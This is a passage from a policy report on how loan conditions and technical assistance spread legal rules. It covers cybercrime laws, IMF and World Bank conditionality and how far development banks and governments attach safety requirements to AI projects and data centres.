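In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU computer worm spread by email from Manila around the world. Philippine prosecutors had to drop the case against their suspect because the country had no law against what he was accused of doing. Other governments realised they might have the same problem.

The following year the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature. Members must criminalise acts such as breaking into a computer or damaging data. They must also give their police powers to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and help one another in investigations. Article 15 requires human rights safeguards on the use of these powers. By the end of 2025 about 80 states had joined, more than 30 of them outside Europe.

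The Council runs its assistance, much of it funded by the EU, from an office in Bucharest that opened in 2014. Lawyers compare a country's law with the convention article by article, comment on draft bills, and meet the officials who will defend them in parliament. Later projects train judges, prosecutors and police. One of the main programmes began in 2013 with seven priority countries: Mauritius, Morocco, the Philippines, Senegal, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Tonga. In its first ten years the Bucharest office worked with officials from well over 100 countries, though some of those countries received little more than a workshop.

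Police and prosecutors had a practical reason to want this help. A detective in Ghana investigating a fraud may need account records from a company in California. Convention members keep contact points open day and night so that one country can ask another to preserve data before somebody deletes it. A country outside Europe can join only if the existing members agree to invite it, and they expect its law to be broadly in line first. If its law falls short, delayed membership is about the worst it faces, and there is no equivalent of FATF's grey list.

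Cybercrime laws spread widely. In 2013, the Council of Europe's own surveys counted about 70 states with cybercrime offences largely in line with the Budapest Convention. By 2020 there were more than 100, and the number with matching police powers had doubled to about 80. Some of these states would have passed laws without any help, and surveys of legal texts don't measure how well the police use them. The Council publishes many figures on training and legislation, but there is much less public evidence on whether trained police solve more cases.

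### Laws used against speech

Several governments added speech offences to their cybercrime laws. The Philippines based its Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 largely on the Budapest Convention, but legislators also included online libel, which the convention does not mention. In 2020 a Manila court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of that crime. Her website had published the article four months before the act became law, but prosecutors treated the later correction of a spelling mistake as a new publication.

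Nigerian police used a vaguely worded "cyberstalking" offence in the Cybercrimes Act of 2015 to arrest journalists. A West African regional court ruled in 2022 that the provision violated freedom of expression, and Nigeria narrowed it in 2024. Tunisia's Decree 54, from September 2022, punishes spreading "false news" online with up to five years in prison, and the authorities have used it against lawyers, journalists and critics of the president.

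The Council of Europe can fairly reply that none of these offences comes from its convention, but that defence is weaker in Tunisia's case. Tunisia had received the Council's assistance for years when it joined the convention in March 2024, about eighteen months after the decree. The existing members let it join without first getting the speech offence repealed. They may have hoped to have more influence over a member than over an outsider, but they gave up their main means of pressure.

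A minister can tell parliament that a cybercrime bill meets an international standard even when only half of its articles come from that standard. The police get new powers as soon as the law takes effect, while the judges who are supposed to limit those powers may need years of training. Rights groups raised similar objections to the UN cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in October 2025 and gives governments a second model.

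### Why aviation got further

Of the three fields, aviation has the best evidence that technical assistance changed what officials do as well as what the law says. A country needed a working regulator to get foreign routes, and its airlines lost business without one, so they could press the government to act, as banks did in countries on the grey list. Passengers at home also benefited. Auditors checked staffing and inspections as well as laws, so a country could not satisfy them just by passing a law.

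In nuclear safety, technical assistance seems to have worked best on radiation sources, where the recipient country's own patients and hospital staff were at risk. It gave the IAEA very little influence over governments that wanted enrichment more than assistance. Cybercrime projects gave police something they wanted, and governments quickly passed the laws. Few governments were as keen to adopt the cybercrime convention's limits on police, and those that left them out did not lose access to any foreign market.

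Even in aviation, tying foreign market access to safety standards doesn't put pressure on every airline. An airline that flies only within its own country loses little from a US downgrade or an EU ban, so its safety depends mostly on whether its own government wants to enforce the rules.

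## Are rules adopted for a lender enforced?

An airline regulator must inspect planes every year for its country's airlines to keep their foreign routes, but a government that has already received its loan may have no similar reason to keep enforcing a law. Individual cases can't show how often governments neglect rules they adopted for a lender. Evaluators at the IMF and the World Bank have examined large numbers of loan conditions, but they know much more about whether governments met the conditions than about whether anyone later enforced the laws.

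### IMF conditions met on time

The IMF sets "structural" conditions, which require a government to change its laws or institutions, as well as targets for matters such as the budget deficit. Its Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from the staff who negotiate loans, studied programmes approved between 1995 and 2004. The office reported in *Main Findings and Recommendations* that governments met only about half of the structural conditions on time.

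The evaluators also graded 1,306 conditions from 43 programmes by how much lasting change each would bring. More than 40 percent required only a plan or a draft law, and about half required a one-off change that the government could easily undo. Fewer than 5 percent required a change in legislation or something equally durable, and governments met fewer than a third of those, or about 20 at most.

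Meeting a condition also made little difference to whether a government kept reforming. The evaluators checked whether each reform led to further reform in the same area. The Bretton Woods Project (2008), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reports that 40 percent of the reforms stalled and 5 percent were reversed. The results were almost identical whether the government had met the condition, met it late or ignored it. IMF staff objected that this was the wrong way to judge a condition, and a single measure can indeed be useful even if no further reform follows. But if conditions are supposed to start a longer process of reform, meeting them should have made further reform more likely.

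Compliance has improved slightly since then. Kincaid (2018), in *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, used the IMF's database and found that governments met 52 percent of conditions on time in 2003–07 and 57 percent in 2010–17. These figures leave out programmes that governments did not complete, which makes compliance look better than it was, but they also count a condition met a month late as a failure.

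Stricter formal penalties did not seem to improve compliance. Until 2009, a government that missed a "performance criterion" needed a formal waiver from the IMF's board to get its next payment, but one that missed a "benchmark" did not. In 2003–07, governments met both kinds of condition on time at the same rate. They may have expected to get the waiver, or IMF staff may have used the stricter kind for harder reforms, which would hide any effect of the penalty.

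The IMF has since dropped structural performance criteria, and its staff now judge a programme's progress as a whole. Some members of the IMF's board complained to Kincaid that staff would call a reform critical when proposing a loan, then recommend the next payment even though the reform was late. The IMF was reviewing its conditions again in July 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026).

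### Draft laws as proof of reform

*Policy-Based Financing at the World Bank* (Bogetić and Chelsky 2023) reports that the Bank's evaluators rated just over three-quarters of its budget-support operations between 2005 and 2018 "moderately satisfactory" or higher. But the evaluators looked mainly at whether the government had hit the loan's targets, and they rarely lowered the rating when a target was a poor measure of the reform. They worked mostly from documents and started from a self-assessment by the staff who had prepared the loan. Since late 2020 they have also rated the quality of the targets and of the prior actions.

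Many prior actions fell well short of a new law. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Quality of Results Frameworks in Development Policy Operations* (2015) counts 107 prior actions that concerned legislation in the fiscal years 2010 to 2014:

| What had to happen before the Bank approved the loan | Number |
|---|---|
| Parliament adopts the law | 11 |
| The government sends a draft to parliament | 64 |
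| The government approves a draft but does not send it to parliament | 17 |
| Officials write a draft that the government has not yet vetted | 15 |

Because the Bank accepts draft bills, a country can receive the money without ever passing the law. The Bank has a reasonable argument for accepting drafts, since a government cannot promise how its parliament will vote. Ghana's government sent a competition bill to parliament in 2009 as a prior action, and the bill was still waiting for approval more than five years later. Where a government loses little by sending a bill to parliament, ministers can submit one they know will fail.

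Drafts that stayed inside the government did worse. About 25 programmes had a prior action of this kind, and the evaluators found later information on nine of them. Seven of the nine, including programmes in Jordan, Morocco and Nepal, had no reported progress by the time they ended. The sample is small, but the lack of information on the other programmes isn't encouraging.

Conditions can also become weaker from one loan to the next. In Vietnam, the Bank had planned to require national standards and a single licensing system for health workers. It settled for a regulation to set up a central database and counted this as partial completion. The evaluators examined several series of loans closely, and only in Peru's did the reforms become more ambitious than planned. In Vietnam and Tanzania, other donors relied on the Bank's loans to coordinate their own payments, so the Bank had a strong reason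 to keep to the schedule.

### After the money arrives

Judging by the IMF's figures, governments let reforms stall far more often than they reverse them. One exception was Kenya, whose government sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in fifteen years and reversed it each time after receiving the money, according to the economist Paul Collier in *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997).

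Lenders find it difficult to withhold money when a government breaks the terms of a loan. In 1992, shortly before an election, Ghana's government gave public employees a large pay rise that broke the terms of a World Bank loan. Ravi Kanbur, then the Bank's representative in Ghana, later described how other donors and companies with government contracts pressed the Bank to pay anyway. The donors had tied their own programmes to the Bank's, and the companies wanted the government to settle its bills. A government that expects such pressure has less reason to fear a penalty.

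### Governments that wanted the reform anyway

Even when a government meets a condition and enforces the law, the loan may not be the reason. Governments that want a reform are more likely to accept a loan that requires it. Because of this selection bias, a researcher who compares borrowers with other countries may credit the loan with reforms the borrowers would have made without it.

Comparing borrowers with non-borrowers can greatly overstate a loan's effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 governments want a data protection law and 50 do not, and that a loan has no effect on either group. With or without it, 80 percent of the willing governments and 10 percent of the unwilling ones will pass and enforce a law. If all 50 willing governments but only 10 unwilling ones accept the loan, 41 of the 60 borrowers (40 willing and 1 unwilling), or 68 percent, will enforce a law. Only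 4 of the 40 non-borrowers, or 10 percent, will do so. A simple comparison would therefore suggest that the loan raised enforcement by 58 percentage points.

Real lending records contain signs of this problem. World Bank evaluators found that governments had carried out some prior actions before the Bank decided to lend, mostly in emergency loans, and concluded that these actions would have happened anyway. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that some economic officials had asked the IMF for specific conditions to strengthen their position at home. Those conditions may have helped the reforms pass, but they did not change what the officials wanted.

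Statistical studies have often failed to separate the effects of loans from the reasons countries receive them. Bogetić and Chelsky describe a study by Bogetić and Smets that found better social policies and institutions in countries with more World Bank policy lending, but the better policies may have attracted the loans. Another study, by Smets and Knack, found no link between these loans and economic stability. Reverse causality complicates that result too, because the Bank requires a stable economy before it approves this kind of loan.

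Selection can also make lenders look less effective than they are. Many governments go to the IMF during a crisis, when their ministries are overstretched and their budgets are shrinking. Such a government might miss half of its conditions and still carry out more reform than it would have without the loan.

In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), Dollar and Svensson studied more than 200 World Bank loans for economic reform. A few facts about a country's politics, such as whether its government was elected and how long it had been in power, predicted about three-quarters of the successes and failures. After adjusting for the Bank's tendency to put more staff into difficult loans, they found no link between success and the things the Bank controlled, such as staff time or the number of conditions.

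This is good evidence that a lender cannot easily make up for an unwilling government. It doesn't show what would have happened without the loans, because every country in the study received one. Later work by Moll, Geli and Saavedra on loans from 2004 to 2013 suggests that the Bank's staff influence results a little more than the earlier study found. Loans did better when the team leader was more skilled and when the targets closely matched the reform, although skilled leaders may have picked more promising loans.

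### Isomorphic mimicry

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue that reforms often fail to change what governments do because a weak ministry copies the laws and organisation charts of a successful one, and donors treat it as a reformer. They call this isomorphic mimicry and compare it to the way some harmless snakes have evolved the colours of venomous ones, which keeps predators away even though the snakes make no venom.

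Global Integrity, a group that tracks corruption, once gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws 99 points out of 100 but found that practice was far behind. Outsiders can read a law in an afternoon, but they need years to find out whether prosecutors charge powerful people. A ministry that copies an approved model can therefore expect funding, while one that tries an unfamiliar method takes a risk, even if the method suits the country better.

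Rules adopted for a lender can go unenforced even when officials sincerely believe that enforcement will follow once a good law is in place. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock think that passing the law first can do damage, because a new agency that takes on too many duties too early may collapse. Its staff then learn to ignore the rules they cannot apply. Andrew Walter found a different problem, "mock compliance", in East Asian banking, where governments could have enforced the rules but chose not to.

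Buntaine, Parks and Buch (2017), in *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, tested a related idea on the World Bank's environmental projects. They argue that when money depends on measurable targets, governments tend to choose easy ones. A government can set up an environment agency or publish an action plan within the life of a loan, but it may need a decade to stop factories from polluting a river. Both the government and the Bank can then report success even though the river is no cleaner.

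On this account, the government does what it agreed to do, and the problem is the agreement itself. Closer monitoring would not help much, since monitors would only confirm that the agency exists. This explanation fits the IMF's 1,306 conditions well, and also the aviation record in West and Central Africa, where scores for law rose much more than scores for resolving safety problems.

Lack of capacity also partly explains why rules go unenforced. Parks, Buntaine and Voytas (2013) found in *What Factors Influence the Success and Failure of World Bank Environmental Projects?* that a project's success depended strongly on how well the country's public institutions already worked. World Bank evaluators similarly found that budget support for environmental reform worked best where bad policy was the main obstacle and worst where the government lacked the capacity to act. A loan condition is therefore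 most useful in a country that could enforce the rule but hasn't yet adopted it.

A weakness of the mimicry theory is that it can count almost any unenforced law as mimicry, including one that officials will enforce five years later when they have the staff. Kenya passed its nuclear law long before it had a reactor to regulate, and calling that mimicry would be unfair. To test the theory properly, researchers need to follow a law for years after the loan closes, which lenders seldom pay for.

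### Where conditions worked

Conditions have worked better when governments had to show results before receiving a large reward. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency founded in 2004, used public scorecards to choose which poor countries could apply for its grants, often worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A country generally had to score better than most countries at its income level on at least half of about twenty indicators, such as immunisation rates and civil liberties, and also had to pass the indicator for corruption. Organisations such as the World Health Organization and Freedom House supplied the scores, so a government could not qualify by reporting its own progress.

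In an early study of the agency's results, *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2006), Johnson and Zajonc found that countries that could qualify improved about 25 percent more indicators after the agency was created than before, after allowing for general trends. They called this evidence substantial but not definitive. Some indicators are much easier to improve than others. For example, a government can shorten the time it takes to register a company without making its courts fairer.

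The agency was also willing to withhold money. In 2016 it suspended its partnership with Tanzania, which lost a planned grant of about $470 million. The agency objected to a disputed election in Zanzibar and to the government's use of a new cybercrime law against free expression. Withholding the grant made the agency's threats to other countries more believable, but Tanzania kept the law, which its government valued more than the grant.

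European Union membership is a far larger reward. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004, after years of adopting the EU's rules on subjects ranging from food safety to banking. Every year the European Commission published a report on how well each candidate was applying the rules, and it could advise against opening or finishing membership negotiations. In 1997 the EU decided not to open talks with Slovakia because of its government's undemocratic conduct. The following year, voters elected a coalition that promised to put the country back on course for membership, and Slovakia joined with the others.

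Ulrich Sedelmeier's *After Conditionality* (2008) found that the new members broke EU law less often than almost all of the old ones during their first four years, judging by the cases the Commission brought against them. Many scholars had expected them to neglect the rules once they were in. Those cases mostly concern the content of national laws and whether governments adopted them on time. But Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib found that good labour laws in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia often became "dead letters" because courts and labour inspectors did not enforce them. Later governments in Hungary and Poland weakened judicial independence, which EU membership was supposed to protect.

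Selection bias affects these cases as well, since the countries that joined the EU badly wanted membership. Still, the scorecards and EU accession share features that most loans lack. The reward was large enough to matter to a prime minister as well as a finance minister. Outsiders judged the country's performance over several years, and governments had seen other countries fail. The EU also sent officials from member states to work inside candidates' ministries, and it could still take a country to court after accession.

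Few borrower states can expect an offer of EU membership. Those that can, such as Albania and Moldova, will have to adopt the EU AI Act along with the rest of EU law before they join, so accession gives them a much stronger reason to regulate AI than any loan does.

### Data protection as a guide to AI

No lender has yet required AI safety rules for long enough to show whether governments would enforce them. Data protection law is the nearest comparison because it is also technical and many of the companies it covers are foreign. Almost all of the 121 economies in one World Bank database have such a law, and 43 require organisations to tell people when a computer makes a decision about them.

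Enforcement lags well behind legislation. In 2025 the Bank surveyed regulators in 53 economies, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. It compared their answers with the minimum set of laws, institutions and practices it thinks a safe digital market needs. On data protection, countries at every income level did well on the law but fell below the minimum on implementation and enforcement. The regulators were describing their own work and may have overrated it, so the gap could be wider.

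A lack of money is a large part of the problem. In low-income countries, 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budget was adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Regulators' incentive to ask for more money would not explain this gap, because regulators in rich countries have it too.

Even with a bigger budget, a regulator may still lack power over a foreign company. Italy fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing people's data, but the company has not paid the fine or deleted the data. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, Meta said it might leave the country. A government may hesitate to enforce the law, even when it is right, if it could lose a service that millions of its citizens use every day.

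The World Bank warns governments against adopting AI rules that resemble other countries' but don't work in practice, and advises those with little capacity to start with the laws they already have. Some have enforced such laws. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises, and Senegal's data protection authority refused to let a company monitor its employees with facial recognition.

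In January 2026 the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of the US company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The government used its 2012 cybercrime act, which is much older than such chatbots. It lifted the ban five days later, after xAI added safeguards.

These regulators could see the harm and end it by ordering a company to stop. It is much harder to find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because the regulator needs people who can run the tests or at least recognise a bad test. Such people are scarce even in rich countries. The Alan Turing Institute found that the United Kingdom's regulators for health, finance, competition and communications all lacked AI-specific knowledge and skills.

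## What do development banks require of AI projects today?

When development banks lend for projects that use AI, they ask mainly about personal data, hacking and unfair treatment. Neither the World Bank's June 2026 statement on digital trust nor the EBRD's May guidance requires anyone to test whether a model could help a criminal make a weapon or attack a power grid. The EBRD's clients already have a binding duty to manage digital risks, while much of what the World Bank has described is still a plan.

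Development banks already finance many kinds of AI work. In NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs*, the consultant Kunal Walia lists a tool for tax officials in Armenia, experiments with local governments in Chile, and data centres in Thailand and Azerbaijan. Walia complains that these are scattered pilots and components with little to connect them. To apply to all of them, a lender's safety rules would have to cover a chatbot, a government database and a data centre.

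### The EBRD's duty and its guidance

The EBRD lends mostly to companies, in a region stretching from central Europe to Central Asia and parts of Africa. Its 2024 environmental and social policy requires clients to identify and manage the digital risks of the projects it finances. Clients must protect their workers' personal data and treat cyberattacks as a threat to the safety of workers and nearby communities. They must also keep checking whether their digital products endanger consumers' health or safety. Banks that pass EBRD money on to other businesses must consider digital risks when they do so.

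The EBRD's *Digital risks* (2026), a 15-page briefing note, explains how clients can meet these duties. According to its disclaimer, it creates no new obligations, and the policy prevails if the two conflict. A client could therefore comply by managing its risks well in another way. But EBRD staff have to judge whether a client has done enough, and they will probably use the note to do so.

A client starts by listing all the digital technology it uses or plans to use. It then works out what could go wrong, taking account of weak national laws or a government that spies on its citizens. Finally, it answers ten questions that identify the most serious risks, including one about data on children and another about telephone and internet services that a government might shut down.

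The seventh question is whether the client uses "high-risk" AI, as defined in the EU AI Act. The definition includes hiring software, credit scoring and AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The question can therefore apply a category that EU legislators wrote for their own market to a company in Uzbekistan that sells nothing in Europe.

For each kind of risk, the EBRD describes the management system it expects to find. The table gives five of them.

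| What the client does | What the EBRD expects it to have |
|---|---|
| Anything (all clients) | A system for managing information security, and a data protection policy |
| Handles large amounts of medical, financial or biometric data | A privacy management system in line with EU law, an international standard or an equivalent national one |
| Uses digital systems to run critical infrastructure | Security management in line with international standards for information and industrial control systems |
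| Monitors workers or manages them by software | Rules on surveillance, and consultation with workers' representatives where applicable |
| Uses high-risk AI | An AI management system in line with the standard ISO 42001 and, where it applies, the EU AI Act |

The EBRD screens AI by how it is used, regardless of how capable the model is. Suppose it lends to an Uzbek bank that uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage. Credit scoring is on the EU's list, so the EBRD would expect a full AI management system, even if the software is a simple statistical model. A chatbot on the bank's website that tells customers when branches open would not trigger the same expectation, even if it runs on one of the world's most capable models, because that use is not on the list.

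The EBRD's approach could become stricter without a change in its policy. The bank requires clients to comply with national law as a condition of financing, and it reports that several countries where it works are preparing or considering laws modelled on the EU AI Act. If one of them passes such a law, the EBRD will be able to hold its clients there to it, even if the national regulator has no staff. This would apply only to the EBRD's clients, and only while the bank is involved.

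### What ISO 42001 asks of an organisation

The EBRD uses ISO 42001 as its standard for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. Like ISO 9001, the well-known standard for quality management, it sets out how an organisation should run itself.

An organisation first decides which of its AI systems the standard will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and make particular people responsible for it. Staff then assess the risks and the possible effects on people outside the organisation. They choose measures to deal with what they find, compare their choices with a list of 38 controls at the back of the standard, and record why they left any out. They then monitor the systems, audit their own work, report to management, correct mistakes and repeat the process.

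The Uzbek bank might discover in this way that its software rejects women more often than men with the same income. It could then require an employee to review every refusal, keep a record of those reviews, and compare the rejection rates each month. ISO 42001 requires the bank to look for such problems and act on them, but it sets no maximum rate of error or bias, so two banks that follow it can treat their customers very differently.

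Organisations can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet the standard. The EBRD expects clients to show that their systems align with it but doesn't require certification, which saves small companies a considerable expense. EBRD staff must therefore judge for themselves whether a client's documents describe what its employees do, and lenders have often been slow to notice when clients comply only on paper.

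A lender would learn little about an AI model's dangerous abilities from certification. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO 42001 certification. The auditors examined how the company manages AI, which is useful to know, but a buyer cannot learn from the certificate whether a particular Claude model would help a novice with a biological weapon.

A management standard does have one advantage over a test result, because its duty to keep assessing risks applies to each new version of a model. According to Walia, large development-bank projects commonly take more than two years from approval to first use. By then the supplier will have replaced the model several times, and a safety test done at approval will describe a product that nobody sells any more. But the client decides which risks to look for, and a mortgage lender has neither the skills nor much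 reason to investigate whether its software can give instructions for culturing a pathogen.

Borrower states have had limited influence over what the standard contains. Only one-third of the members of the committee that develops international AI standards come from developing countries, according to the World Bank's 2026 *World Development Report*, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. An even narrower group wrote the Basel banking rules that spread to poorer countries. Governments can at least join the AI standards committee, and the report urges them to do so.

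### The World Bank's conditions, contracts and compacts

The World Bank's strongest instrument for AI rules is budget support, which its June statement ties to AI governance, data protection and cybersecurity. A government is bound only when a specific loan makes a specific law a prior action. The statement's only example is Cameroon's civil registration law, which does not show that the Bank has obtained a rule on AI.

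The second instrument is the contract for a digital project. The World Bank has announced cybersecurity and data protection requirements for these contracts but not yet introduced them, and the announcement does not mention AI. A data protection clause would control which patient records a hospital feeds into a model, for example, but would not help the hospital find out what else the model can do.

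How widely these clauses apply will also depend on which loans the Bank counts as digital. Patchamuthu reports in *IDA in Focus* that the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest states, has 42 active digital projects in 38 countries, worth $4.98 billion. Another 206 projects in 65 countries have some digital component. In Zambia, for instance, health teams use AI to read chest X-rays when screening for tuberculosis. If a government bought such a system through an ordinary health loan, a clause written for digital projects might not apply to it.

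The third instrument is a new kind of agreement called a Country Compact for Digital and AI. The World Bank intends these compacts to contain commitments on digital trust, which would influence how it designs and funds AI programmes in that country. The Bank already has a similar arrangement for electricity. In January 2025 twelve African governments presented energy compacts, which set targets and list reforms. Those compacts guide later lending, but the loans are separate contracts. If the digital compacts work the same way, a government that breaks a promise in its compact will lose money only if a loan contract also includes that promise.

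Kazakhstan shows what a compact is likely to cover. The World Bank invited it to take part in June 2026, and Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov said that the government was ready to do so. Pavlenko (2026), in *World Bank invites Kazakhstan to join its global digital economy*, lists the standard subjects:

- connections and infrastructure
- digital government services and identification
- data regulation and cybersecurity
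- digital skills
- the expansion of AI ecosystems

This list includes AI as an industry to expand, while the rules concern data and security. Each agreement follows the country's own priorities, so a government could ask for more. Kazakhstan might have reason to, since its talks with the Bank also covered a project called Data Center Valley. A country that hosts large data centres needs to protect what tenants store there, which could include model weights.

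The World Bank Group's first digital strategy, launched in Seoul on 20 October 2026, has a similar balance. Preparing countries for AI is one of its four priorities. All four include cybersecurity and protections for privacy and against fraud, according to the World Bank (2026). The strategy favours "small AI", meaning cheap tools for a single job, such as recognising a crop disease or tracking a shop's stock.

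This preference makes the Bank's silence on dangerous abilities easier to defend. A program that recognises diseased leaves cannot plan a cyberattack, and testing it for that would waste money. But a tool that looks small to its user can run on a very large model. Malawi's farming chatbot Ulangizi, for example, uses OpenAI's technology. The supplier's safety tests matter for such a tool, even though the farmer only wants advice about maize.

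The Bank also plans to offer a shared service from which countries can rent AI computing power as they need it, starting in Africa and Latin America (Paul (2026), in *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access*). The service will need rules on who may use the chips and for what, and the Bank could write them into its terms without waiting for any parliament to pass a law.

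Besides setting conditions, the Bank pays for institutions that could make safety rules work. It has helped Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Sierra Leone set up national teams that respond to cyberattacks, and helped Rwanda improve its existing team. These teams are the offices most likely to hear first about an attack involving AI, so a government that wanted reports of AI incidents could build on them.

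### Data centres and the World Bank's private lender

IFC, the World Bank Group's lender to companies, has helped finance the kind of site where model security matters most. In Johor, Malaysia, it provided early funding for a data centre that commercial lenders would not yet support. The developer, Yondr, later sold the project to Vantage Data Centers. The finished campus will have 300 megawatts of capacity, enough to run advanced models for a very large number of users.

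A lender has unusual leverage at that stage because the project may not go ahead without its funding. The World Bank credits the Johor project with attracting other investors and expects it to create jobs and strengthen Malaysia's control over its data. The Bank plans to judge its data-centre work in general by measuring jobs, private investment and the use of digital services. It also wants strong data protection, but none of the measures it names would show whether someone could steal a copy of a model from a data centre.

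IFC requires its clients to meet eight environmental and social standards, which it adopted in 2012. They cover matters such as working conditions, pollution and the safety of local communities, and none is specifically about digital technology. The World Bank reports that IFC now also includes "digital trust standards" in the checks it makes before investing. The Bank doesn't name those standards in its statement, so a company outside the process can't tell from it what IFC would require.

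A published IFC standard on AI would affect far more than IFC's own loans, because many private banks apply IFC's standards under the Equator Principles. If IFC added a rule on data centre security, some of those banks would probably have to apply it to sites that no development bank had financed.

### Strategies and voluntary tools at other banks

The Asian Development Bank's new digital strategy for 2026 to 2030 promises help with cybersecurity, privacy, data governance and the responsible use of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Asian Development Bank launches digital transformation strategy focused on AI and inclusion*. These provisions would bind a borrower only if they also appeared in the bank's safeguard policy or in a loan agreement.

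Since 2019, the Inter-American Development Bank's fAIr LAC initiative has given governments in Latin America and the Caribbean guides and self-assessment tools for the ethical use of AI. Officials can use them to check a planned system for bias before buying it, but are not required to. The China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank adopted its digital infrastructure strategy in 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

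The African Development Bank and these other lenders already require borrowers to assess the social risks of their projects. That general duty could cover an AI system that wrongly cuts people off from a benefit, even if the policy never mentions AI. It is less likely to cover a model's dangerous abilities, because staff who have spent their careers on resettlement and pollution would not think to ask about them. The EBRD's note helps by turning the general duty into questions a loan officer can put to a client.

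Development banks may come to ask similar questions about AI projects. The World Bank plans to work with other development banks on a common way to assess and measure digital risks, and the banks' environmental rules became more alike through this kind of contact. Adding a question about dangerous AI capabilities would be easier while the banks are still drafting the shared method than after a dozen have adopted it.

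### Two positions in one World Bank report

The *World Development Report 2026* gives borrowers conflicting signals about severe risks. In chapter 9, on regulation, the World Bank says development banks have "a critical role" in spreading norms for governing AI through their loans and advice. In the foreword, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, advises developing countries to "leave it to the rich world" to agonise over whether AI will doom humanity.

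Poor countries largely missed the first Industrial Revolution, and Gill thinks they must not miss this one. The foreword lists other dangers, including lost jobs, political repression and dependence on foreign technology, as reasons to act quickly. This is a reasonable position for a finance minister with few experts. Only 23 percent of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, and another year without it does definite harm, while the chance of an AI catastrophe is very hard to estimate.

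But frontier-safety requirements also address dangers less extreme than human extinction. A pandemic that began with a model's help would spread beyond rich countries, as would a computer worm. Poor countries have fewer hospital beds and security engineers, so they could suffer more from either. Gill's advice does not distinguish these risks from extinction, and a busy official could easily take it as permission to ignore them all.

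Chapter 9 puts more emphasis on the risks of leaving the rules to others. It proposes minimum safeguards shared by all countries, because poorer ones may otherwise drop protections to attract investors. It also reports that 118 countries, most of them developing, have joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Rich countries already do most of the work on severe risks, and the chapter treats the absence of other countries as a problem to solve.

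The two passages are compatible if "AI governance norms" means privacy, fairness and human rights, which take up most of the chapter. It discusses the EU's rules for the most powerful models only briefly, as an example of cybersecurity law. On this reading, the banks would spread many AI norms but not those about dangerous abilities, which is roughly what the EBRD's note does.

Neither passage commits the World Bank to anything. Bank staff wrote the report, and a disclaimer warns that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank's board or the governments the board represents. The only source cited for the sentence about the banks' critical role is work by Jeremy Ng, a Bank lawyer who co-wrote the report. The report is better evidence of what one group inside the Bank wants than of what the Bank's loan officers do. When the Bank published the report on 4 August, its announcement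 warned that, without deliberate action, AI could create "new risks for safety, rights, and social cohesion" (World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026)).

### Complaints about digital harm

A requirement protects people better if they can complain when a borrower breaks it. *Digitalization, development banks and deficiencies*, the 2026 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, explains why the banks' complaint systems fit digital projects badly. The banks designed them for harm that staff could list in advance and locate on a map. People count as "affected" if they live near the project, which makes sense for a dam but not for a welfare database, which can affect someone at the other end of the country.

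Time limits cause a similar difficulty. The World Bank's Inspection Panel accepts complaints until 15 months after a loan closes. Villagers whose homes are flooded by a project will notice long before then. But a government may use an AI system for ten years and update it repeatedly, so the version that harms somebody might not exist until after the deadline.

People also have to know that software was involved, and many countries don't require anyone to tell them. A woman who didn't know that the Uzbek bank's software had rejected her mortgage application might blame her income or the clerk. The EBRD requires its clients to provide a way for people to complain, but she would have no reason to use it.

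The article recommends that the banks reconsider what they are accountable for, to whom, and through which procedures. It argues that small changes won't be enough, because these procedures were already hard for ordinary people to use before the banks turned to digital projects. Some small changes would still help, such as requiring borrowers to tell people when AI has affected a decision and accepting complaints for as long as the AI system is in use.

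The idea of an affected community would be even harder to apply to severe risks. If thieves copied a model from a data centre that a development bank had financed, they could use it to attack a hospital on another continent. The patients would have no connection with the project and no reason to know it existed. Complaints could do little for them even under better rules, so a lender concerned about this risk would have to check the site's security before releasing the money.

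## What do governments and the United Nations attach to AI assistance?

The US government sets security rules for some foreign data centres when it approves chip exports, rather than when it lends money. Its AI loans and grants come with almost no published safety conditions. China, the European Union and the United Nations also have not announced that countries must test AI models to get their help. Their help mostly comes with a preferred supplier, or a view about who should control data and protect people's rights.

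| | United States | China | European Union | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | American companies, sometimes with local partners | Chinese contractors for most state loans | Suppliers the EU trusts | No preference |
| Data | Can stay in the buyer's country | Under the national government's control | Privacy rules close to EU law | Help with data skills |
| Security | Binding rules for exported chips | General aims | Advice on cybersecurity | A subject for discussion |
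| Human rights | Little mention | Left to each state | A stated aim | A stated aim |
| Severe-risk testing | At home only | Voluntary cooperation | In EU law only | Scientific reports |

*Norms that come with each offer of AI assistance.*

### Security terms on exported chips

American companies design most of the chips that run advanced AI models, so the US Commerce Department can decide which foreign data centres get them. In November 2026 the department agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres that US companies run there.

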